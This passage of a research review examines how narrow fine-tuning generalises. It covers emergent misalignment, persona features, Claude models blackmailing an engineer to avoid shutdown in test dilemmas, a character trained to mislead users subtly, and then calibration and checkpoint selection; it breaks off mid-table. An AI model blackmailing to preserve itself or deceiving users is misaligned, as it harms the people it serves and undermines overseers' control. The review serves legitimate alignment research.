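A question about money activates only the general feature, so its output is 0.96, nearly as high as for medicine. Confining the bad advice to medicine would require the weights $(0, 5)$, a change about five times as large. Nothing in the training data favours that solution, because no example shows good advice on another subject. Adding one such example, with input $(1, 0)$ and required output 0, would make $(0, 5)$ the only exact fit.

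If the medical feature were as strong as the general one, the output on the money question would be 0.5. How far a behaviour spreads therefore depends on which features the model already has and how strongly the training prompts activate them. This fits the gradual decline that Li and colleagues measured.

Researchers have looked for such general features inside real models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one method, persona vectors. Starting from a description of a trait, a program collects activations from responses that express it and from responses that don't, and subtracts the averages:

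$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model generates text strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. A developer can also use $v$ to monitor whether fine-tuning is shifting the model's character, without waiting for an answer that reveals the shift.

Wang and colleagues didn't choose a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features and had trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. The search went as follows:

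1. They measured how much each feature's activity on the test prompts rose after training on wrong answers, and kept 1,000 candidates.
2. They added each candidate to the original model's activations and checked whether misalignment appeared.
3. They subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned models and checked whether misalignment went away.

The most powerful of their ten final features, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active in pretraining text when a morally questionable character is speaking. They propose that making such a character more likely lowers the training loss because it makes wrong advice on any subject more likely, but that it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely. In mixed datasets, the feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the test prompts still showed no misalignment at that level.

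Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the causal role of such features during training. They found 20 in a model tuned on bad financial advice and added a penalty that stopped training from strengthening them. Averaged over six other subjects, the penalty cut misalignment on general prompts by 93% but made the models only about 4% less likely to give the narrow bad advice they were trained to give. The narrow and broad behaviours can therefore be separated, even though ordinary training produces them together.

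It is less clear whether every dataset pushes a model in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues had reported that models trained on different harmful datasets shared nearly the same "misalignment direction", but Li and colleagues found this only for datasets in similar formats. In one Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, close to zero. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model instead raised the rate to 15.3%. The shared character may therefore be several related characters. This would also fit Wang and colleagues' observation that models trained on insecure code talked more about control, while those trained on bad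 advice gave more harmful advice.

### Traces of the training topic in unrelated text

Narrow tuning can also shift a model's activations on unrelated text, whether or not its replies change much. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through models before and after tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They converted this average into words, and also added it to the tuned model's activations while it wrote. For a model tuned on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and with the average added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a text headed as a baking method.

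They then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained on. The agent identified the broad subject or aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only exchange messages with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If all the training texts are about baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking on every input, even unrelated ones. To test this, they computed the average difference between the tuned and untuned models' activations, then replaced the tuned model's activations along that direction with the untuned model's values. Loss on the training documents rose in all three models tested, which suggests the bias had helped predict those documents. In two of the models, loss on ordinary web text fell, so the bias had been making that text harder to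 predict. In the third, loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing activations along control directions had a similar effect.

These models were trained on 40,000 documents per false belief. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts weakened the trace substantially. The trace disappeared in the smallest Llama model, but that model also learned the false facts less well. Using fewer documents had the same drawback. Tuning on broad chat data left little or no trace, which suggests that the uniformity of the data matters more than fine-tuning itself.

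This kind of bias reaches far beyond the training data, but it is closer to the houseplant model recommending a nursery for tax advice than to the flexible politeness or caution that a developer might want. Minder and colleagues attribute the bias to uniform training data. A hundred answers about one subject are uniform in this way, so a model tuned heavily on them might carry a strong trace of that training even if its answers on other subjects looked normal.

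### Traits that developers wanted

The clearest test of intended behaviour comes from Anthropic. Some of its earlier Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well. The rate of bad behaviour across three test dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%.

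The next version of the data used the same kind of dilemma, but the assistant explained its ethical reasoning. The team got these answers by adding instructions to the prompt, then removed the instructions before training. Bad behaviour on the test fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Yet training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, so the test result alone would have misled a developer into thinking the problem was solved.

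A quite different dataset did better. In it, a user facing an ethical problem asks for advice, and the assistant, which has no tools and faces no temptation itself, gives a thoughtful answer. About three million tokens of these conversations matched the best result on the dilemmas, which had taken about 85 million tokens of dilemma data. The resulting model also did best overall in an automated audit. These results depended on the quality of the answers. When the team skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

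Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. A large mixture of the two cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. To check whether the models were just reciting the documents, the team compared several versions and found that those that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. This doesn't quite rule out recitation, since training on more text could have improved each measure separately.

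Good behaviour also seemed to depend partly on a name. In a test that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on constitution documents answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Behaviour that depends on a surface cue such as a name is partly template-like, even if it is sophisticated.

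OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found less generalization from documents than Anthropic did. OpenAI trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI between pretraining and the final stages of training. Misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made little difference. Differences in the models, documents or later training could each explain the disagreement with Anthropic, so neither result settles how such documents affect models in general.

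Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out that Claude would act harmfully in situations their tests don't cover, and that they don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than chat data.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tried to instill a whole personality. It trained three models of four to eight billion parameters to adopt 11 characters, including a humorous, a loving and a malicious one. The first stage trained each model to prefer a stronger model's in-character replies to its own ordinary ones. The second stage was one epoch of SFT on 12,000 transcripts the model had written, in which it described its character or talked to a copy of itself.

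To test whether the character lasted, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model replied. A classifier then guessed which of the 11 characters had written the reply. Its F1 score, which is 1 when every guess is right, was between 0.66 and 0.84 after the first stage and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the second. The trained characters also persisted better than characters created by a prompt alone when the model was told to drop any role-play. But the classifier can rely on style, so a model that had only copied a character's style thoroughly would be as easy to classify as one whose values had changed.

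Another experiment tested the models' choices more directly. A prompt named two of about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. A judge inferred the choice from the reply. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training as the loving character. The models also became less likely to choose traits opposed to their new character, although the written description had not listed those traits.

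Standard multiple-choice tests gave an even better check, because Maiya and colleagues scored them from the probability of each option, so writing style could not affect the results. After training as the malicious character, which was meant to mislead users subtly, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67% to 54% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The loving version scored 65%. The malicious character had trained on plausible but wrong answers to LIMA's open questions, so its tendency to answer wrongly had apparently carried over to a new format. However, the malicious version of Qwen 2.5 7B lost less than a point on the same test.

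### Brought out or newly taught

Several of these findings favour elicitation, at least for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A single score for each answer contains far less information than a written example, so the model must have supplied most of the detail of the malicious character. Some of the models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. The "toxic persona" feature also supports elicitation, but less strongly than it seems to, because the autoencoder was trained on pretraining text and could only describe changes in terms of features that already occurred there.

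Zhang and colleagues compared tuned models with their pretrained versions. If tuning only uncovered old behaviour, the same questions should draw harmful answers from both. The correlation averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model's behaviour accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation between questions. The pretrained models had not been trained to follow instructions, which may have lowered the correlation.

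A cleaner test requires control over pretraining, so Askin and colleagues pretrained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two coherent kinds of answer, one of which they labelled "misaligned". They trained the model to give the other kind everywhere, then to give the misaligned kind in one narrow setting. The misaligned answers spread more widely from tasks that the model had learned well. For a hard task, they also spread more widely when pretraining had contained more of them. Both results suggest that fine-tuning draws on what the model has already learned, but the artificial answers had no harmful meaning, so the results can't show where a model's character comes from.

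Developers can use the same mechanism to their advantage. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models were trained on different documents about the principles they should follow, then given identical alignment fine-tuning. They ended up with different values, so the fine-tuning examples alone didn't determine the disposition. The same hundred examples could therefore instill caution in one model and only a cautious tone in another, depending on what each had learned before.

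### Very few experiments vary the number of epochs

All of this evidence is about narrow data, but heavy tuning also involves repetition. The table below compares the main results, with a dash where the number of epochs is unclear.

| Study | Distinct examples | Epochs | Distance of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 6,000 per subject | — | General questions, mostly on other subjects | Misaligned after wrong answers, not after correct ones |
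| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | 5,900 | 1 | General prompts | Misalignment rose from 0% to 40% |
| Askin and colleagues | 4,100 per subject and task | — | Other subjects and tasks | Spread easily to new subjects, less easily to new tasks |
| Kutasov and colleagues, dilemmas | About 10,000 | — | Similar dilemmas, then separate audits | 22% to 15% on the dilemmas, no gain in the audits |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | About 3 million tokens | — | Dilemmas unlike the training data, then an audit | About 1% on the dilemmas, best overall in the audit |
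| Maiya and colleagues | 12,000, after preference training | 1 | Later turns, choices between traits, quizzes | Character persisted, and some quiz answers changed |
| Minder and colleagues | 40,000 | — | Unrelated web text | Training topic readable from activations |

Most of these datasets are larger than those used in heavy small-data tuning, and two of the clearest effects needed only one epoch of SFT. The experiments show that narrow data can change behaviour broadly, but they don't show that repetition causes this. If anything, Betley and colleagues' comparison suggests the opposite, since training on fewer examples with more repeats led to less misalignment for the same number of updates.

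In a small comparison, Askin and colleagues trained a Llama model on a misaligned teacher's answers to harmless prompts, keeping the data fixed and varying only the number of epochs. This kind of training can pass a trait from one model to another even when the trait doesn't appear openly in the text. The student's average misalignment rate was 31.9% after one epoch, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three, so nearly all of the effect was present after the first. This is limited evidence about heavy tuning, because three epochs is far fewer than 30 and the student was copying a teacher that already had the trait.

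Training loss gives some indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment generally increased as loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules to find one that fitted the data equally well with less broad misalignment, but the largest improvement on their 320 questions about harm was about two points out of 100. Heavy tuning drives training loss close to zero, so it might spread a trait further, though their runs lasted only about 300 updates. A model that lowers its loss by memorizing particular sentences may also change differently from one that does so by adopting a general tendency.

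The two-feature example gives a similar prediction under simpler conditions. When training starts from zero, every pass moves the weights along the same line, so the narrow and broad behaviours grow together. When the output on medical questions reaches 0.5, the output on the money question is 0.48, and further passes raise both until the model fits the training data exactly. Extra epochs would strengthen a trait that was already generalizing, without making it broader relative to the trained behaviour. A real model can also memorize, which this example leaves out.

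Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more epochs on the same data with their penalty in place. Misalignment gradually came back, even when the penalty was strong. It also came back when they froze all the later layers, so the model wasn't simply undoing the restriction there. Replacing the activations at the penalized layer with the original model's removed the misalignment again, and a new search found other features in that layer that could produce it. Penalizing those features as well kept misalignment lower. In this case, the extra epochs allowed training to produce the same broad behaviour through other features.

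## What repeated training does to a model's confidence

Few of the experiments on distant subjects varied the number of epochs. The evidence on how repetition affects a model's confidence is better, because theory predicts the effect and a multiple-choice test is enough to measure it.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

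$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose the houseplant model answers ten quiz questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.11, or 11 percentage points. If more training raises every confidence to 0.99 without changing an answer, all ten answers fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.70, and the ECE rises to 29 points. A model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.70 would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help identify the three mistakes. ECE therefore measures whether confidence is at the right level overall. Researchers use ranking measures to test whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones.

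### Token probabilities, whole answers and words

A token probability concerns only the next token. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, it might be equally likely to begin with "Canberra" and with "The capital is Canberra". Its first token then has a probability of only 50%, even though the model always names Canberra. Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid this problem because the answer can be a single letter.

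To measure confidence in a longer answer, researchers multiply the token probabilities, average them, or sample several answers and check how well they agree. The results can differ widely. If 199 tokens in a 200-token solution have a probability of 0.99 and the one number that matters has 0.40, the average is 0.987 and the product is 0.054. Neither is a good estimate of the chance that the solution is right.

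Confidence stated in words is ordinary output text, so SFT can train it directly. After 30 epochs on hedged answers, the houseplant model might sound doubtful while assigning a probability of 0.99 to each word of "I may be wrong about this".

Models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that the confidence levels stated by reasoning models cluster heavily around a few high values, and that reinforcement learning doesn't change this. Adding an SFT stage before reinforcement learning to teach a wider spread of values reduced calibration error across 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are much worse calibrated than base models when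 asked for their confidence, whatever chat format the prompt uses. These findings are about post-training in general, while the evidence on repeated passes comes mostly from token probabilities.

### Why repeated passes raise confidence

Suppose training multiplies a model's token scores $z_j$, also called logits, by a factor $c$, which is the same as dividing the temperature by $c$. If $y$ is the correct token, the loss becomes

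$$L(c) = -\ln \frac{e^{c z_y}}{\sum_j e^{c z_j}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-c\,(z_y - z_j)}\Big)$$

When the correct token ranks first, every difference $z_y - z_j$ is positive, so every term in the sum shrinks as $c$ grows. The loss keeps falling towards zero without ever reaching it, and the model's top choice stays the same. When another token ranks first, at least one difference is negative, and for large $c$ the loss rises roughly in proportion to $c$. With two tokens whose scores differ by 2, the numbers are:

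| Factor $c$ | Probability of the top token | Loss if it is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.002 |

On fresh examples, the model's top choice is sometimes wrong, and the loss from those mistakes keeps the scores from growing too far. If a model is right 70% of the time on two-way choices, its loss on fresh data is lowest when the top token has a probability of 0.70, a score difference of only 0.85. Repetition removes this limit. After enough passes, the model has memorized the examples it used to get wrong, so the last column of the table no longer applies to the training set, though it still applies to new text.

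Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained an image classifier for 350 epochs. After epoch 150 its test loss rose, entirely because of the images it misclassified, while the loss on the images it classified correctly kept falling. They point out that a network can scale up its scores by enlarging its weights, and that the loss reaches its minimum only when the weights are infinitely large. A LoRA run that freezes the final layer can't enlarge that layer's weights, but it can still widen the differences between scores by changing the layer's input activations.

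Confidence rises more slowly as it gets higher, because the push on the correct token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The push drops from 0.1 at a probability of 0.90 to 0.01 at 0.99. A small learning rate also slows the rise, so a run may end before confidence has risen very far, but this only delays the effect. When Ruan and colleagues extended training at a low learning rate to 20 epochs, test perplexity climbed to 16, about the same as with a rate ten times higher, while accuracy stayed above 70%.

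Weight decay shrinks the trained weights slightly at every update, so they stop growing when the shrinkage balances the gradient updates. In LoRA it shrinks only the added weights, which pulls the model back towards its pretrained state. Early stopping also limits confidence, but it can reduce accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the best calibration on validation data made significantly more mistakes on the test set.

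### How overconfident tuned models become

The problem is older than chat models. Guo and colleagues concluded in 2017 that neural networks were becoming less well calibrated even as their classification error fell. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 among the evidence that fine-tuning makes language models overconfident. GPT-4's post-training included reinforcement learning, so that case doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. *BaseCal* (2026) lists several causes that researchers have proposed, including forgetting and overlap between the fine-tuning and pretraining data.

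Ruan and colleagues measured calibration in their run on 100,000 mathematics examples, using the average token probability of each sampled solution as the model's confidence in it. ECE rose from 14.5 points after epoch 3 to 20.4 after epoch 10, when most solutions had a confidence above 0.9. This average probably overstates the model's confidence in its final answer because a solution contains many routine tokens, so the increase in ECE is more informative than either figure alone.

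Much smaller datasets appear in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023), which tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA and no weight decay on six sets of questions with two to four options. Every model had 5,000 updates of four examples each, so the smaller sets went round more often. A model that was always certain would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and the last column shows how close each model came to that:

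| Dataset | Distinct examples | Approximate epochs | Accuracy | ECE (points) | ECE as share of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | About 600 | Over 30 | 67.4% | 31.2 | 96% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18 | 66.3% | 31.0 | 92% |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 9 | 84.7% | 13.4 | 88% |
| Winogrande-medium | About 2,600 | 8 | 73.4% | 23.0 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | About 5,000 | 4 | 78.7% | 16.1 | 76% |
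| BoolQ | About 9,400 | 2 | 86.1% | 4.0 | 29% |

The more often a model had seen its examples, the closer it came to complete certainty. The six tasks also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of repetition, but they fall in the order the derivation predicts. On Winogrande-small, where each question has two options, the model was right two thirds of the time, yet its average loss was 3.15. Giving each option a 50% probability would have produced a loss of 0.69.

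The effect on ranking is much less regular. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested six models on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, using 12 ways of computing confidence. It discarded answers starting with the least confident and measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. After SFT, this ranking was worse in 112 of 216 combinations and better in 104. About 40% of the changes were statistically significant, and those were also split almost evenly between better and worse.

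The same study trained on 100 to 2,000 examples with the number of updates fixed at 2,500, so it made 20 times as many passes over the smallest set as over the largest. The number of examples made a significant difference to the ranking in only 13 of the 216 combinations. With three runs per setting, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects. Still, the result fits the idea that repetition mainly raises confidence, which can leave the order of the answers mostly unchanged. Average token probabilities rose over ten epochs, often without better answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose from one epoch to the next without better quality in 45% of cases, and with better quality in 8%.

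### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature chosen to minimize loss on validation data. For the earlier classifier, which was right 70% of the time but 99% confident, that temperature is about 5.4. Applying it lowers the classifier's confidence to 70% without changing its accuracy.

Other repairs change the training. Wang, Shi and colleagues first let the model adapt to the style of the task, then treat examples with a low loss as already known and penalize confidence on those examples only. One version of the penalty is label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct token slightly below 1. With a target of 0.9 in a two-way choice, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by 2.2, instead of continuing to fall as the difference grows. Applying the penalty to every example lowered accuracy, because the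 model then learned less from the unfamiliar ones.

Many different sets of weights fit a small training set almost equally well, and Bayesian methods average predictions across them. If one set gives an option a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average is 0.50, so confidence falls where the training data doesn't settle the answer. Yang and colleagues use the Laplace approximation to estimate the range of plausible LoRA weights after ordinary tuning. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) learns the range during training and averages the predictions from four samples of the weights. An ensemble similarly averages the predictions of separately trained models.

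The table gives ECE in points on two of the small datasets:

| Model and repair | Study | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no repair | Yang and colleagues | 26.1 | 30.8 |
| Temperature scaling | Yang and colleagues | 4.6 | 12.8 |
| Laplace approximation | Yang and colleagues | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | Lin and colleagues | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, no repair | Wang, Shi and colleagues | 16.5 | 20.5 |
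| Temperature scaling | Wang, Shi and colleagues | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Ensemble of three models | Wang, Shi and colleagues | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| Label smoothing on known examples | Wang, Shi and colleagues | 4.8 | 8.9 |

The unrepaired Llama 2 models in this table are the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, so choosing a checkpoint by accuracy did little to prevent overconfidence. Temperature scaling worked far better on ARC-Challenge for Yang and colleagues than for Wang, Shi and colleagues. Their models and validation sets differed, and it isn't clear which difference matters. The result for Bayesian-LoRA may be partly due to label smoothing, which Lin and colleagues applied during training. Lin and colleagues report the same figures for the unrepaired model as Yang and colleagues, whose listed settings don't include smoothing.

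Lin and colleagues tuned a 14-billion-parameter model for mathematics problems with written reasoning. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 12.2 points after ordinary tuning, 10.7 with temperature scaling and 5.8 with Bayesian-LoRA. Accuracy was within about a point of 50% in all three cases. Temperature scaling seems to help less on these problems than on short multiple-choice answers.

There is some theoretical support for temperature scaling on familiar data. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) analyses simple classifiers whose calibration error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where a model can only just fit its training data. Temperature scaling removes the peak. In that setting, choosing the regularization strength to minimize error and then adjusting the temperature gave the lowest test error and very good calibration.

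Temperature scaling leaves more calibration error on unfamiliar subjects. Yang and colleagues tuned a model on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, fitted the temperature on the same kind of question, and then tested the model on computer science, engineering, law and health. Accuracy fell from 78% to between 37% and 48%. ECE on the new subjects was 21 to 28 points without temperature scaling and 16 to 23 with it, compared with 7 on OpenBookQA with it. Temperature scaling removed about the same fraction of the error on the new subjects as on OpenBookQA. But accuracy had fallen much further than confidence, and a temperature fitted to familiar questions can't correct for that.

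Penalizing confidence during training carried over to new subjects better than temperature scaling did. Wang, Shi and colleagues also tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on business, culture, history and psychology. Expected calibration error (ECE) on those subjects was 16 to 21 points with temperature scaling, and 3 to 10 points when training penalized confident predictions on examples the model already knew.

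If training has ranked a wrong answer above the right one, temperature scaling can make the model less confident in the wrong answer but can't correct it, because it keeps their order. Similarly, lowering the temperature couldn't break the repetitive loops that hyperfitting prevented.

### Overconfidence and the three readings

Overconfidence is a disposition in the sense that it spreads well beyond the training topic. A model tuned on school science also becomes too sure of its answers about law. But the derivation of this effect doesn't depend on what the examples contain, so a hundred rude answers would produce it as readily as a hundred polite ones. Overconfidence on distant topics is therefore not evidence that a dataset's politeness or caution has also spread.

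Memorized wording would also raise token probabilities, mainly where new text resembles the training set. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found some sign of this in reading comprehension and mathematics, where confidence tended to be higher for items more similar to a training example. The relationship was statistically significant in some cases but weak, so resemblance to the training set explains only a small part of the differences in confidence.

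Wang, Shi and colleagues sorted OpenBookQA questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then tuned it on equally large sets with different shares of known and unknown questions. The more known questions a set contained, the worse the calibration, both on OpenBookQA and on other tests. With only known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates while confidence kept climbing, until it averaged above 85% for right answers and for wrong ones. With only unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Tuning that mostly elicits answers a model can already give may therefore be especially likely to make it overconfident, because the model soon ranks the right answers first and can then lower its loss only by raising its confidence in them.

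The link is too unreliable to use as a test for elicitation. Removing a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. High confidence after tuning could come from a memorized template, a disposition, an elicited ability, or any mixture of them.

A change in expressed doubt is more informative if its direction depends on the content of the training set. The models that Wu, Li and colleagues trained on "incapable" reactions said "I don't know" far more often than those trained on the opposite belief, and a general rise in confidence can't explain that difference. In the houseplant quiz, higher confidence alone wouldn't change any of a model's picks, so a model that chooses "not sure" more often after tuning now ranks the options differently. The caution in its training data is the likely cause if a second model, tuned for as many epochs on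 blunt, confident answers about the same plants, doesn't show the same shift.

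## Choosing the final model by human judgment instead of validation loss

A 30-epoch run can produce 30 checkpoints, from which the developer must choose one to release. The textbook rule is to choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. In heavy small-data tuning, that checkpoint usually comes from the first few epochs, so the rule discards most of the training. OpenAI's InstructGPT project and the LIMA team both dropped the rule because later checkpoints seemed to write better answers.

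### How InstructGPT's developers chose

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on 12,725 prompts with answers written by hired labellers. There were fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because the team made several training examples from some instructions by varying the solved examples inside them. Supervised fine-tuning ran for 16 epochs. The models overfit on validation loss after the first epoch, but further epochs raised both the human ratings and the scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers a labeller would prefer. The team chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score on validation prompts, because that score had predicted human preferences better than validation loss.

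The reward model predicted about 72% of labellers' choices, or 70% for labellers whose rankings it hadn't trained on. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the model predicted a labeller's choices nearly as well as another labeller would. But its scores also reflected the labellers' instructions. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when they produced the model's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A checkpoint with a high reward score could therefore be more helpful without being more truthful.

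The 16-epoch models were mainly a baseline. For InstructGPT, OpenAI ran only two epochs of SFT before reinforcement learning, mixed in 10% pretraining data, and chose a learning rate that gave low validation loss on both the SFT and pretraining data. OpenAI therefore selected models by the quality of their answers when SFT was the last step, but relied partly on loss when more training was to follow.

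### How the LIMA team chose

Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples and had ChatGPT grade the model's answers. Perplexity and grades both rose during training, and models of 7 and 30 billion parameters showed similar trends. With a batch size of 32, the curves for the largest model cover roughly epochs 2 to 13. ChatGPT's grading favoured headings and lists, and the grades changed by only about a third of a point on a six-point scale.

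Two quantities that both rise over a training run will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated, so the result doesn't show that rising perplexity is a good sign.

The team chose a checkpoint by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs, using 50 development prompts that had no reference answers. ChatGPT's grades seem to favour a later checkpoint. The paper doesn't explain this difference or mention whether the people judging the answers knew which checkpoint had produced each one.

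The same researchers wrote the 50 prompts and 200 of the training prompts, so a checkpoint that did well on the 50 may have suited their interests and phrasing more than the public's. Weak answers to some of the 50 also led the team to add the six examples with a specified structure to the training data. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this kind of overlap by splitting their data by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both training and validation.

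### What 50 prompts can establish

Suppose a reader compares a checkpoint's answers to 50 prompts with those of a fixed reference model, and the two models are equally good. The reader should prefer the checkpoint about half the time. If the 50 comparisons are independent, the standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

or about 7 percentage points. A checkpoint could easily score 43% or 57% by luck.

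Picking the best of several checkpoints adds to the problem. The largest of six independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the checkpoints from epochs 5 to 10 were all equally good, the apparent winner would have an average score of

$$50 + 1.27 \times 7.1 \approx 59\%$$

That is a false edge of 9 points. In practice, all six checkpoints answer the same prompts, and a prompt on which the reference model does badly helps them all without changing their order. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the false edge shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$:

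| Prompts | Standard error (points) | False edge of the best of six, independent errors | False edge, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Detecting a small difference takes many more prompts. If readers truly prefer one checkpoint to another 55% of the time, it takes about 780 prompts to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

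Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this kind of false advantage in 75 completed runs on mathematics and common-sense questions. Each run had 10 to 31 checkpoints. They split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 on the other. Nearly all of the apparent gain was luck, even though each half had at least 250 questions.

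Choosing the model this way didn't inflate LIMA's published scores, because the main evaluation used 300 other prompts. An unlucky choice could still have left the team with a slightly worse model.

### Shared taste

If the people choosing the checkpoint and the people grading it share a preference, a separate test set doesn't correct for it. Suppose both groups give long, tidy answers a 10-point advantage, whether or not they are accurate. Using 800 prompts reduces the sampling error to below 2 points, but the 10-point advantage remains. The test then correctly predicts that such readers will like the model, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are more accurate.

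Such tastes are common, judging by the ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed and the votes in Chatbot Arena. Screening the raters can make their tastes more uniform. The LIMA team kept the crowd workers with the highest agreement scores, and OpenAI selected labellers partly for how well their rankings matched its researchers'. This removes careless workers, but it can also exclude people who want something different from an answer. OpenAI therefore also tried labellers who hadn't taken the screening test, and their preferences were similar, though both groups came from the same vendors.

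An automated judge doesn't solve the problem, because it may have the same biases as human judges. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on 50 comparisons, giving half a point when only one of two judges called a tie. Agreement was 82% between crowd workers and 78% between crowd workers and GPT-4. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so GPT-4 may have agreed with crowd workers as often as they agreed with one another. But high agreement doesn't show that either judge is right, since both may be rewarding the same superficial feature, such as headings. Checking facts separately and comparing answers of similar length would help more than adding another judge with the same biases.

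### Choosing by task success

A program can check the answers to some tasks, which avoids the problem of taste. Chang and colleagues tested three selection rules on 60 mathematics runs of 249 to 756 updates, and on 12 new runs with common-sense questions. The table gives accuracy on fresh questions, in percentage points relative to keeping the last checkpoint:

| Rule | Mathematics | Common sense |
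|---|---|---|
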